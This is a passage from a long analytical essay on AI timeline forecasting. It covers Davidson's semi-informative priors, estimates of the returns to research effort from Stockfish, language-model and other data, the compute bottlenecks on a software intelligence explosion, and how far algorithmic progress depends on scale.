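| Combined, by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% | – |
| Combined, by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% | – |

The central combined forecast starts with a weight of 30 percent on each definition and 10 percent on human-level AI being impossible. Davidson then shifts weight away from the definitions that gave the highest probability of success by 2020.

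He published 2100 figures only for the combination. Applying his formula to the central case gives 18 percent by 2100 for calendar years and about 21 percent for researcher-years. The two figures are closer than in 2036 because he projects that hiring will slow after that year.

### Objections

Research builds on earlier research, so nobody could have built human-level AI in 1957, even with luck. Davidson accepts this and offers a version in which success requires several separate achievements. When he uses calendar years and keeps the chance of success in the first century fixed, the chance by 2036 rises from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two achievements and 6.9 percent with a hundred. This is because the method moves probability out of the early decades and makes no assumption about how many achievements are still missing.

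If a forecaster assumes that three independent achievements were still missing in 2020 after 64 years of attempts at each, the chance of human-level AI by 2036 falls from 20 percent to 0.8 percent, even with Laplace's generous first-trial probability. But to know how many were missing, the forecaster has to judge how far away human-level AI is, which is the kind of judgement Davidson wanted to avoid.

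A reader of the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's guide, *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, argued that a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. Davidson's study contains a good answer to the first objection. Trials can be arbitrarily small, provided that the first-trial probability shrinks with them, and he used increases of 0.01 percent in his own calculations. The forecaster is really choosing a spread of probabilities over the total effort required, which she can do without mentioning trials. But she still needs a basis for that spread, and the historical comparisons behind 1/300 are as weak as Davidson says.

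Measuring effort in researcher-years raises a related problem, because if cumulative effort began at zero, the first researcher-year would contain infinitely many 1 percent rises. Davidson avoids this by assuming that some work took place before 1956 and that the total was already growing steadily. At 11 percent growth, that earlier work would equal about nine years of research at the 1956 level, which seems high because the field had only just been named. Assuming one year's worth instead adds about 230 failed trials, but lowers the chance of human-level AI by 2036 only from 8.0 to 7.2 percent.

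The start date is also arbitrary. If each calendar year is a trial and the first-trial probability is 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of success by 2036 from 4.2 to 4.8 percent, and moving it to 5000 BC lowers the chance to 0.22 percent. Davidson replies that an ancient year should count for much less than a modern one. Weighting years by population, economic growth or technological progress gives 139 to 220 trials before 1956 and a chance of about 3 percent. A later start makes more difference when the initial probability is high, because it removes failures that would have lowered the estimate. In the high case for researcher-years, starting in 2000 raises the chance from 15 to 25 percent.

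Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, defended Laplace's original rule in the comments on Davidson's (2021) forum post, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*. He pointed out that the Dartmouth organisers had been very optimistic and that the choice between days and years hardly matters after several decades. He also suspected Davidson of counting the same failure twice. We may know that human-level AI is a highly ambitious goal only because 65 years of work have not achieved it. If so, that failure has already lowered the first-trial probability.

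Davidson replied that the goal would also have looked ambitious in 1956, since it meant automating nearly all labour, but he conceded that hindsight might have made his range too cautious. Using a first-trial probability of 1/100 instead of 1/300 raises the researcher-year result from 8 to 13 percent.

He also gave an example in which a higher first-trial probability produces a lower forecast. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that human-level AI is impossible, and otherwise uses Laplace's rule. The rule makes early success so likely that, after the failures up to 2020, she should be 92 percent sure it is impossible, which leaves a 1.6 percent chance of success by 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the failures are less surprising, and the chance by 2036 is 6.3 percent.

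### The calculation from the end of 2026

Almost six of Davidson's sixteen years have passed. Stanford HAI's newer count of papers, which grew 8.8 percent a year, is the best available guide to growth since 2021. The calculation below keeps his 11 percent annual growth up to 2020, uses 8.8 percent from 2021 to 2036, and assumes that 2026 ends without human-level AI.

When hiring slows, cumulative effort at first keeps growing faster than the number of researchers, because the total still reflects the earlier pace. After *t* years, it has grown by a factor of

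$$1+\frac{\ln 1.11}{\ln 1.088}\left(1.088^{\,t}-1\right)$$

which is 1.82 by the end of 2026 and 4.53 by the end of 2036. The number of trials in any period is the logarithm of the growth in cumulative effort divided by the logarithm of 1.01.

| Step | Calculation | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate, as virtual failures | 299 years × 4.23 | 1,265 |
| Failures, 1956–2020 | 64 years × 10.49 | 671 |
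| Failures, 2021–2026 | ln 1.82 / ln 1.01 | 60 |
| New trials, 2027–2036 | ln (4.53/1.82) / ln 1.01 | 92 |
| Chance of success by 2036 | 92 / (1,265 + 671 + 60 + 92) | 4.4% |

If growth had stayed at 11 percent, the answer would be 5.0 percent. With growth of 6.3 percent, the rate for papers in 2024, it would be 3.8 percent, and with growth of 20 percent it would be 7.6 percent. Most of the fall from Davidson's 8 percent therefore comes from the passage of time rather than slower growth.

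His assumptions about computing have proved less accurate. Epoch AI's dashboard shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, spending on the largest run would have grown from 4.6 million dollars to a billion in a little over four years, rather than sixteen.

The calculation counts every year since 2020 as a failure. The woman in isolation would therefore be slightly less hopeful at the end of 2026 than she was six years earlier, while someone who had watched AI systems learn to write software and prove theorems would have good reason to be more hopeful. Davidson never meant his probabilities to be final, and he says that for some people the evidence he leaves out is the most important they have. It was easier to argue in 2021 that nobody could interpret that evidence reliably. A forecaster who relies on 4.4 percent today ignores a lot of relevant evidence.

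The same inputs also give an estimate of the remaining labour. After 1,996 real and virtual failures, even odds of success require another 1,996 trials. That means almost 29 doublings of total effort, or about 400 million times all the work done so far. If 750,000 people now do AI research, the world's 10 million researchers would need more than 300 million years to do that much work.

The method therefore gives a modest chance that human-level AI will arrive within the next few doublings of effort, and a large chance that human labour can never produce it. In one of Davidson's examples, the number of researchers grows at 4.3 percent a year until 2100 and then stays constant. The chance that nobody has built human-level AI is 60 percent after 300 years of effort and still 41 percent after 1.2 million years.

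## How much progress extra research labour buys

Davidson's method gives each percentage rise in cumulative effort a chance of producing human-level AI, but it does not measure how much AI software improves as effort accumulates. Economists study this with an equation that relates a technology's growth to research labour. Its most important parameter is the returns to research effort, or *r*, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. Central estimates for AI and related software range from about 0.8 to 3.5. A thousandfold improvement in software would require cumulative effort to grow about 5,600-fold at the low end and sevenfold at the high end.

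### The equation of idea production

The model that Davidson borrowed from Charles Jones is a special case of the equation that *Estimating Idea Production* fits to software:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta\,E^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, so the left side is its proportional growth rate. *E* is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how growth responds to the number of people working at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, and if λ is 0.5, doubling them raises it by 41 percent. The exponent β describes how quickly the easy ideas run out. Davidson's version sets λ to 1, and his φ equals 1 − β.

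Suppose λ and β are both 1, and 100 researchers make a program 40 percent more efficient in a year. Once the program's efficiency has doubled, the same 100 researchers can improve it by only 20 percent a year, and it takes 200 to improve it by 40 percent. After ten doublings, a 40 percent yearly improvement takes more than 100,000 researchers.

For efficiency to keep growing at a steady rate, the gain from extra researchers has to cancel the loss from harder ideas. If effort grows at rate *g_E* and efficiency at rate *g_A*, this requires λ*g_E* = β*g_A*, and so

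$$r=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}=\frac{g_A}{g_E}$$

When growth is steady, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as yearly effort, so *r* is also the number of doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative effort. Making software *F* times as efficient therefore requires *F*^(1/*r*) times the cumulative effort. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much labour as the one before. That is 2.4 times if *r* is 0.8, 1.6 times if it is 1.4 and 1.2 times if it is 3.5. A thousandfold improvement takes about ten doublings, and these factors then compound to 5,600, 139 and 7 respectively.

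Much of the interest in *r* comes from people asking whether AI could improve itself on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains why 1 is the threshold. If AI systems did all the research, doubling software efficiency would double the research labour available from the same chips. Progress would then speed up if *r* were above 1, because the next doubling of efficiency would need less than twice as much labour as the last, and slow down if *r* were below 1. When people do the research, 1 is not a threshold, although the labour needed still rises steeply as *r* falls.

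Forethought supports this form of the equation by comparing it with solar panels and transistors, whose costs have fallen by a roughly constant proportion with each doubling of cumulative production. These examples concern production rather than research, and Forethought calls most of its evidence speculative or indirect. It also points out that *r* cannot stay constant forever, because if there is a limit to what software can do on given hardware, *r* must fall to zero as researchers approach it.

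### Estimates for software

The best data come from computer chess. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, record how much playing strength each new version gains. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho converted these gains into the amount of extra computing that would have had the same effect. They measured effort by the number of tests run each day on the project's shared testing platform. They fitted λ and β to 255 observations between 2013 and 2024 and got an *r* of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

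For four other fields, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They measured effort by using OpenAlex to count the people who had published on each subject. One average cannot determine both λ and β, so they started with a very wide range of possible values, which put *r* anywhere between about 0.03 and 37, and then narrowed the range to the values that fitted the average.

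Ho and Parker Whitfill later applied the same method to language models, using papers as the measure of effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists their estimate as 1.89. The table gives a 95 percent interval for chess and a 90 percent interval for each of the other fields.

| Field | Record of efficiency | *r* | Range | Growth in cumulative effort for a thousandfold improvement | Same, across the range |
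|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 2013–2024, frequent updates | 0.8 | 0.53–1.12 | 5,600-fold | 480 to 460,000 |
| Linear programming | doubled every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.25–3.10 | 530-fold | 9 to a trillion |
| Computer vision | doubled every 9 months, 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.82–2.42 | 139-fold | 17 to 4,600 |
| Reinforcement learning | doubled every 11 months, 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.46–3.67 | 75-fold | 7 to 3.3 million |
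| Language models | average growth rate | 1.9 | 1.07–3.21 | 38-fold | 9 to 640 |
| Boolean satisfiability | doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.28–6.90 | 7-fold | 3 to 220 |

Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. Boolean satisfiability programs search for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The figure for it measures how much practice, rather than computing, a program needs to play Atari games.

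These estimates are a weak basis for a forecast. The highest one in the table depends on a remark in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had improved satisfiability programs at least as much as better hardware had. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho combined this remark with the two-year doubling of Moore's law. The chess figure is based on far more data, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives it more weight for that reason. But the chess figure measures labour by counting tests, which is odd because the number of tests depends on available computers as well as on developers with ideas to try.

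Chess also shows that the simple ratio of growth rates can be badly wrong. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and its testing by 23 percent, which gives an *r* of 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value. On the fitted values, 23 percent growth in testing can sustain only about 19 percent growth in efficiency, so most of the past rate was temporary. The ratio is reliable only when both growth rates have settled, and nobody has detailed enough records to check whether they have for language models.

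The evidence for the equation is stronger in chess than in the economy as a whole. Economists who apply it to American productivity get an *r* of about 0.3, but when Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho refitted the same data, they could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. They could rule this out for the chess engine Stockfish, though they warn that developers may have done more testing whenever progress looked promising, in which case progress caused some of the testing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes their work as the most detailed study of returns in software but still finds the evidence inconclusive.

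### Why the growth of effort decides the answer

*r* is roughly the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort, so doubling the measured growth of effort halves *r*. Halving *r* squares the factor by which cumulative effort must grow. If a forecaster expects a 139-fold increase and then learns that effort had been growing twice as fast as she thought, her forecast must rise to more than 19,000-fold.

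Much of the spread among the estimates in the table comes from this. Computer vision improved much faster than satisfiability programs, yet its *r* is less than half as high. The simple ratios imply that the number of authors grew by about 90 percent a year in vision and about 9 percent in satisfiability. The count for vision included only papers that OpenAlex also classed as deep learning, a label that few papers carried in 2012. If researchers moved into deep learning from older methods of computer vision, the count recorded them as new labour. If the number of vision authors had grown at the same rate as the number of satisfiability authors, vision would have an *r* of about 11.

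*Estimating Idea Production* acknowledges that nobody knows how wide to draw such a field. Narrow measures often grow faster because they start from a smaller base, but they leave out useful work in neighbouring fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network. Language models rely on them, but the idea came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses the labour behind it.

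The same problem arises with the staff of the leading laboratories. Ho and Whitfill estimated that OpenAI's staff had grown at a continuous rate of 0.85 a year since late 2022. This rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so staff grew 2.3-fold a year, not by 85 percent. They put the growth of algorithmic efficiency at 1.1 in the same units, or threefold a year. Dividing 1.1 by 0.85 gives an *r* of 1.3. Converting both rates to ordinary percentages first would give 200 divided by 134, or 1.5, which is wrong because percentages exaggerate the faster of two growth rates.

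The table below applies the ratio to language models with different measures of efficiency and effort. Its last column uses a combination of staff and computing that Ho and Whitfill also considered.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Papers, growing 8.8% a year | OpenAI staff, growing 2.3-fold | Staff and computing, growing 3.2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4.8 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 3-fold | 13 | 1.3 | 0.96 |
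| 10-fold | 27 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | 49 | 4.8 | 3.6 |

All four rows have some support. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates from threefold to tenfold a year, along with a study that found gains of only 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. It also notes that the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds gains somewhat above the earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. The highest estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which follows the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute and includes improvements made after the main training run.

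Tadepalli uses 2.5-fold growth for efficiency and 2.4-fold growth for effort, and gets an *r* of 1.07 with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The main input is the rate of decline in the computing needed to *run* a model at a given level on difficult science questions, because that determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips could support. According to Tadepalli, learning the true growth of efficiency would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether software could keep accelerating by itself, while learning the true growth of effort would remove only 11 percent.

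That ranking depends on laboratory headcounts being the right measure of research effort. Tadepalli considers growth in effort of about 90 to 216 percent a year, a range that excludes the growth rate of every measure of the field as a whole. Switching from OpenAI's staff to the number of AI papers changes *r* tenfold, as much as switching between the disputed efficiency estimates of 1.5-fold and 60-fold.

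A high *r* from a broad count of researchers and a low *r* from a narrow one can still imply similar amounts of labour. Suppose efficiency triples every year and has to rise a thousandfold. If the count includes 750,000 AI researchers, and their number has always grown by 8.8 percent a year, cumulative effort is about 9 million researcher-years. It must grow 1.7-fold, which takes another 6 million researcher-years. If the count includes only 10,000 people at the leading laboratories, and their number has always grown 2.3-fold a year, cumulative effort is about 12,000 researcher-years. It must grow about 200-fold, which takes another 2.4 million researcher-years.

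The factors by which effort must grow differ more than a hundredfold between the two definitions, but the total labour needed differs less than threefold. A forecaster who took *r* from the laboratories and past labour from the whole field would get nearly 2 billion researcher-years. Mixing the definitions this way distorts the estimate more than choosing either one. Used consistently, both definitions give a waiting time of a little over six years, as long as growth continues. If hiring stops now, the whole field's 750,000 researchers would need about eight years to supply their 6 million researcher-years, while the laboratories' 10,000 would need more than two centuries to supply their 2.4 million.

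### Counting computing as part of the effort

Leading laboratories have increased their computing faster than their staff, so counting only staff credits them with progress that computing made possible. Ho and Whitfill therefore treated research effort as a combination of labour and computing.

They estimated that OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year, a continuous growth rate of 1.3. To decide how much weight to give computing, they used the company's 2024 research budget. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing, so computing's share was 59 percent. Adding pay in shares and other research computing, and leaving out staff who do no research, raised this to about 75 percent. They chose a weight of two-thirds, which makes the weighted growth of effort 1.15 and lowers *r* from 1.3 to 0.96.

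A second adjustment matters more if hardware stops improving. Suppose computing accounts for two-thirds of effort and remains constant. Doubling the number of researchers then raises effort by only about 26 percent, so each doubling of labour produces a third as much progress as it would if computing doubled too. Ho and Whitfill conclude that all their estimates of *r* should be divided by three, which puts them all below 1. Their estimate of 1.9 for language models becomes 0.6, and a thousandfold improvement needs about 55,000 times the past labour instead of 38 times. The figure of 0.96 becomes 0.32, and the same improvement needs billions of times the past labour.

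These numbers depend on the assumption that labour can partly make up for missing computing, at a rate that can be inferred from a company's budget. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this on data from four laboratories and got opposite answers from two reasonable models. Forethought makes a smaller adjustment, lowering *r* from roughly 1 to 4 while computing grows to roughly 0.5 to 2 when it does not, because researchers could learn more from small experiments and better software reduces the computing each experiment needs. Its starting range is higher than most of the estimates because it includes an allowance, plausibly a doubling, for new abilities that measures of efficiency miss.

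Ho and Whitfill also see a bias in the other direction. OpenAI's researchers learn from academic work, and both labour and computing have probably grown more slowly at universities than at the leading companies. Including universities would therefore lower the estimated growth of effort and raise the estimate of *r*. But the best ideas for very large models may come mainly from people who can test them at that scale, in which case counting academics in full would overstate their contribution.

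Cunningham and colleagues propose a similar measure of effort, an average of each input's growth weighted by spending, but they include the computing that laboratories use to run AI systems as researchers. They found no public data on how much computing laboratories use this way. As laboratories hand over more of their research to AI systems, a measure that omits this computing will understate the growth of effort and make *r* look higher than it is.

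### Duplicated work and harder ideas

Extra labour can produce less progress than expected for two reasons, which *r* combines into one number. Researchers working at the same time may duplicate one another's work or have to wait for the same result, which the exponent λ captures. Ideas may also get harder to find because earlier researchers took the easy ones, which β captures. Spreading the same work over more years reduces duplication, but it doesn't make ideas easier to find.

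The fitted value of λ for Stockfish is 0.39, so ten people working for a year achieve as much as one person working for about two and a half years. The fitted value of β is 0.48, which means that ideas for improving Stockfish got harder to find fairly slowly. Most of the diminishing returns came from adding effort all at once.

The formula *F*^(1/*r*) assumes that effort keeps growing at its old rate. On that assumption, with the unrounded values for Stockfish, a thousandfold improvement multiplies cumulative effort by about 4,400 and takes roughly 40 years. If effort stayed at its present level, cumulative effort would rise only 67-fold, but the work would take about 300 years. If the same *r* came entirely from ideas getting harder to find, with λ equal to 1, the project would need 4,400 times the past labour whether or not effort kept growing. To estimate how much labour human-level AI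 would take, rather than when it will come, a forecaster therefore needs to know λ as well as *r*.

λ and β can rarely be estimated separately, because when effort and efficiency both grow steadily, many pairs of values fit the data equally well as long as their ratio is right. American productivity and the number of American researchers rose so closely together that 67 years of data are about as informative about the separate exponents as three independent observations would be. A common choice for the American economy is a λ of 1 and a β of 3.1, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 and 2.4. Both give a ratio, *r*, of about 0.3. For computer vision, the estimate of λ ranges from 0.3 to 6, and its central value of 1.4 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which is hard to believe.

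The value of λ would matter most if the supply of labour jumped. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems. Going from 10,000 human researchers to 20 million would be a 2,000-fold increase, which would speed up progress 2,000-fold if λ were 1, 45-fold if λ were 0.5 and about 20-fold at the value for chess.

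Even the lowest of these may be too high. Ho and Whitfill object that the equation sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, implying that enough researchers could finish any project in five minutes. Real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The evidence for the equation comes from fields whose labour grew over years, so it tells us little about a thousandfold increase in a few months.

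Increasing the research budget speeds up progress even less than increasing labour by the same proportion. *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation could affect the economy, uses a λ of about 0.4 for labour, based loosely on Stockfish. It multiplies this by 0.35 to get a λ of 0.14 for spending, because a larger budget does not buy proportionally more labour. On these figures, doubling the number of researchers would raise the pace of progress by 32 percent, compared with 10 percent for doubling the budget.

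### Hanson's square root

Hanson reached a similar view about crowding before any of these estimates existed. In 2016 he told critics of his em scenario that, in the cases where people had measured it, progress rose with about the square root of the number of researchers. At that rate, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress ten times as fast.

Hanson also argued that most innovation comes from outside formal research, and that advances in one area often depend on advances in others. If progress were proportional to the number of formal researchers, countries would be spending far too little on them, and those that spent more should grow much faster. He saw little sign of this, though he allowed that studies vary and there could be a modest effect.

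The comparison between countries is weak evidence, because countries that don't fund a discovery can still benefit from it. Research could therefore matter a great deal to the world's growth without making the countries that fund it grow faster than the rest. The square root has better support. Stockfish's λ of 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, is close to Hanson's 0.5 and far from 1. *Estimating Idea Production* also cites a review of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort.

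AI's record since 2016 is compatible with the rule that the pace of progress rises with the square root of research labour, but cannot confirm it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on a combined index of tests grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years as in the two years before, and growth in METR's measure of task length sped up by 40 percent. If labour is measured by staff, which grows 2.3-fold a year, it increases 5.5-fold in two years, and progress should become 2.3 times as fast under the rule. If it is measured by the number of papers, it increases 1.2-fold, and progress should become 1.1 times as fast. The observed speed-ups fall between these two predictions, neither of which accounts for ideas getting harder to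 find. But the acceleration came in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the rule does not explain why it came then.

Hanson's claim about formal research fits AI less well. Nearly all notable models now come from industry, and the leading laboratories employ people to find better ways of training them. He was right that progress also depends on advances elsewhere, above all in chips. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of recent progress to better algorithms and the rest to more training compute and data. Developing better algorithms also requires computing power for experiments. The same source estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast with AI tools speeds up overall progress by only 15 to 20 percent.

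His use of economic doublings to measure AI's progress is the part of his argument that fits worst. At 3 percent a year, the world economy grows by 23 percent in seven years, or less than a third of a doubling. In the seven years to 2026, the training time needed to match GPT-2 halved more than nine times. Even if crowding makes each extra researcher much less useful than the last, a field can still progress faster than the economy if it adds researchers and computing quickly enough.

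## How far software would have to improve on current hardware

A forecaster can use the returns to research effort, *r*, to calculate the labour needed for a given improvement in software, but must estimate the size of that improvement separately. If hardware stops getting better, software has to provide all of the remaining improvement needed for human-level AI, and plausible estimates of that improvement range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 20 billion.

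### Three meanings of current hardware

So far, "current hardware" has meant a fixed total stock of chips. It could also mean today's chip designs, or the computing power used in today's largest training run. If only the designs are fixed, chips stop getting faster or cheaper, but companies can buy more of them. If the total stock is fixed, a laboratory can still enlarge its biggest run by taking chips from other work or training for longer. If the size of the largest run is fixed, all further gains have to come from software.

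The choice matters because even the biggest training runs use a small part of the world's computing power. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimates in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published by the news site Transformer, that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would have used about half of them for three months, which he thought irresponsible because OpenAI also needed chips for its users and experiments.

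Many runs in 2026 have been smaller than that. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, this figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the largest Claude models may still have used more. A fair round figure for a frontier run in 2026 is therefore 10²⁶ operations, though the largest runs could be several times bigger.

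Korinek and McKelvey counted 10.7 million H100-equivalents in the United States in 2025. Together these could perform about 2 × 10²⁹ operations in a year at the rate implied by Josh You's estimate. Each costs about 20,500 dollars a year, based on Korinek and McKelvey's figures. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) caps spending on the largest training run at about 1 percent of world output, which is now about 1.2 trillion dollars. At that cost per H100-equivalent, this is enough for 9 × 10²⁹ operations.

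| What stays the same | What can still grow | Largest training run, operations |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designs | The number of chips, up to 1% of world output | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Total stock of chips | One run's share of the chips, up to all those in the United States for a year | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Largest training run | Software only | 10²⁶ |

No laboratory could get every chip in the country for a year, so 2 × 10²⁹ is a generous limit for a single run. Assuming that chip designs stay fixed also restricts researchers less than assuming a fixed stock of chips, because the number available for experiments can keep growing.

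### Separating software from hardware

Davidson describes the growth of AI training as a product of three terms:

$$\text{effective compute}=\text{software}\times\text{operations per dollar}\times\text{dollars spent}$$

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for algorithm quality. A new algorithm that halves the compute needed for a given result doubles effective compute, just as doubling the number of chips would.

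The software term is the hardest to measure. Laboratories adopt better algorithms and buy more chips at the same time, so a better model could owe its improvement to either. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues separated the two by first putting 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then fitted

$$C=k\ln F+b$$

where *C* is a model's ability, *F* is its training compute, *k* is how much ability rises with computing power and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Meta trained the models in each generation by the same recipe, so the differences between them come from computing power. The average value of *k* was 0.168.

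Once *k* is known, any improvement that computing power does not explain can be attributed to software. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing this by *k* (0.168) and taking the exponential gives 5.9, so the computing needed for a given level of ability fell about sixfold a year. Total ability at the frontier rose by 0.55 a year, so software accounts for a little over half of the gain. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to a 4.5-fold yearly increase in computing power, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of 4.4-fold since 2010.

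The sixfold figure is much less certain than that agreement suggests. Each Llama generation supplied only four models. The latest generation implies that software improved 20-fold a year, while the previous one implies fourfold. The full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year. Tracking the models with the best algorithms, instead of those with the highest scores, gives a central rate of ninefold a year.

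Older estimates are lower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the efficiency of language models doubled every eight months from 2012 to 2023, rising about 22,000-fold in all.

| Estimate | Period | Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain if it lasted six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, reconstruction | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 86-fold |
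| Epoch AI, eight-month doubling | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 512-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, highest-scoring models | to 2025 | 6-fold | 47,000-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, best algorithms | to 2025 | 9-fold | 530,000-fold |
| MIRI, least computing for a given score | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 17 million- to 47 billion-fold |

The newest evidence supports the higher rates. Kaplan says better algorithms have driven most of the growth in AI's abilities in recent years, although he calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for research. The Transformer article puts GPT-4's training at 25,000 older chips running for 90 to 100 days, which works out at roughly 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A 2026 Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations therefore used at most a few times as much computing power as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and it can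 do far more.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, thinks outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. If published figures are too high for recent models, anyone who uses them will credit computing power with some of the progress that came from software.

A second Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives Kaplan's comparison of models before and after the final stages of training. After pretraining, the first stage, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, with errors of 0.904 and 0.902. After the final stages, they scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower error than either, 0.876, but scored 137. Most of o3's advantage therefore came from later training, mainly reinforcement learning. This later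 training also takes computing power, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of software.

Averages over past years may already be out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the prediction errors of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. More computing power could have caused some of the acceleration. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text.

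### Improvements that need scale

All of these rates depend on the assumption that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing power in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by removing improvements from a small modern language model and measuring how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, all the changes they tested, including replacing an older type of neural network, reduced the computing power needed 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for improvements they could not test, such as better training data, brought the total to 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

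Training models of different sizes revealed most of the missing progress. Until about 2017, language models commonly used a network called an LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. The transformer, which replaced it, gains more from each increase in computing power. In the experiments, its advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a modest level of accuracy and 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to a typical large training budget of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage.

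In 2022, developers also learned to train on more data for a given model size, which gave a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes this as correcting a mistake, which can be done only once. Everything else contributed 2.6-fold, bringing the total to 3,360-fold. Counted in doublings, 88 percent of the reconstructed progress came from the two changes whose benefit grows with scale.

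The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million parameters, and a small error in its estimate of how LSTMs improve with size would change the 352 considerably. It also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, which one estimate it cites equates to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But it gives a good reason to doubt that software would have improved 22,000-fold if computers had stayed as they were in 2012. Gundlach and colleagues think that at 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny training run, the gain over the period could be as low as 20-fold. They compare this with a 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

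If computing power were frozen in 2026, algorithms would keep the gains they already deliver at 10²⁶ operations, but those gains would stop growing. A 20-fold improvement is 4.3 doublings and a 3,360-fold improvement is 11.7, so if the historical ratio held, software would advance a little more than a third as fast on fixed hardware. *r* would fall in the same proportion.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the direction of this effect but expects it to be small, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months or every year, too short a time for training compute to grow much. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the company's software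 appears to have improved 3.3-fold. If the company reran the new algorithms with only 10²⁵ operations, the old ones would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a 2.5-fold improvement. Measured in doublings, the second gain is about a quarter smaller than the first.

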